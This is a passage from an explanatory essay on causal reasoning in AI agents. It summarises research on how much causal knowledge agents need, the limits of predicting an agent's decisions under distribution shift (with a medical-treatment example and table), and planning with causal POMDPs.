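This theorem doesn't use Reichenbach's principle, but its assumptions exclude many of the cases that cause trouble for it. The transition probabilities must not change over time, which rules out a search engine that is redesigned. Every state must be reachable from every other, so the sea level can't be part of the state if it only rises. The agent must also observe the whole state, so no hidden group may affect what happens next. The assumptions do allow training data distorted by selection, because they concern the environment rather than the data,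 but an agent misled by such data would probably fail at some of its goals.

Richens and colleagues also show that adapting to new conditions requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose the state at each moment consists of two variables, X and Y, and X influences Y within the same time step. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each combination of X and Y is after each action. It doesn't need to know which variable influences the other, and these probabilities generally don't reveal it. But if somebody started to control X directly, the agent would need to know the direction of influence. An agent could therefore be very good at pursuing new goals and still mistake a correlation for an influence when its environment changed.

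### Predicting an agent from its behaviour in one environment

Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that an investigator can see what the agent would do under every shift. In practice, people often have to decide whether to deploy an agent after watching it in only one environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much those observations reveal about what the agent will do elsewhere. It assumes that the agent chooses whatever is best according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the observed environment.

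One of Bellot and colleagues' examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The AI will now treat patients who take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one of its two possible values. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on every probability in the original environment. The table gives the probability of a good outcome.

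| | Original environment | Blood pressure fixed, model A | Blood pressure fixed, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

In both models, hidden traits such as fitness affect blood pressure as well as the outcome, but the models make different predictions for a patient whose blood pressure changed. An AI with model A would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with model B would choose treatment 0. Nobody could tell from the AI's behaviour in the original environment which model it had, even with unlimited observations.

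Behaviour is sometimes more informative. Bellot and colleagues derived an exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision after an intervention that sets known variables to known values. The condition is easier to meet if those values were already common in the original environment. Observing the agent in several environments also helps. But an observer who knows only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, can't rule out any decision. Moving an AI system to a new hospital may be a shift of this kind, since patients can differ in ways that nobody has listed.

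Data from the new population can narrow the possibilities, but not always by enough. In the example, suppose 90% of the new patients have high blood pressure, compared with 40% of the original ones. An observer who knows this and uses the bounds that Bellot and colleagues derived still can't rule out either treatment. Some knowledge of the causal structure, such as which variables have no hidden common cause, can give tighter bounds. But an observer who relied on Reichenbach's principle would know only that a correlation between blood pressure and outcomes had some causal source, which is true in both models.

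### Planning when nobody announces the shift

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent knows which shift has occurred. The agent starts with a causal model and a set of possible shifts, each an intervention on that model. It assigns a probability to every combination of state and shift, and updates these probabilities after each observation. For example, a delivery robot that moves from a temperate city to a colder one could gradually work out whether the friction of the road has changed or its view has got worse.

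Ceriscioli and Mohan proved that when an agent is uncertain about the shift as well as the state, the value of the best plan is still a convex, piecewise linear function of the agent's probabilities, so a standard family of planning algorithms still applies. Their proof starts from a causal model, however, and doesn't address how the agent would learn one from misleading data. Their interventions also change how a variable responds to its causes without adding new common causes, so a single shift of this kind can't make two independent faults dependent the way selection does in the garage.

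Even someone who knows all the new probabilities may not be able to identify the shift. Suppose somebody alters a fair coin's results so that 75% are heads. They could be changing half the tails to heads, or all the tails to heads and half the original heads to tails. The two shifts produce the same probabilities as long as the coin is fair. If the coin were replaced with one that always landed heads, the first shift would give heads every time and the second only half the time.
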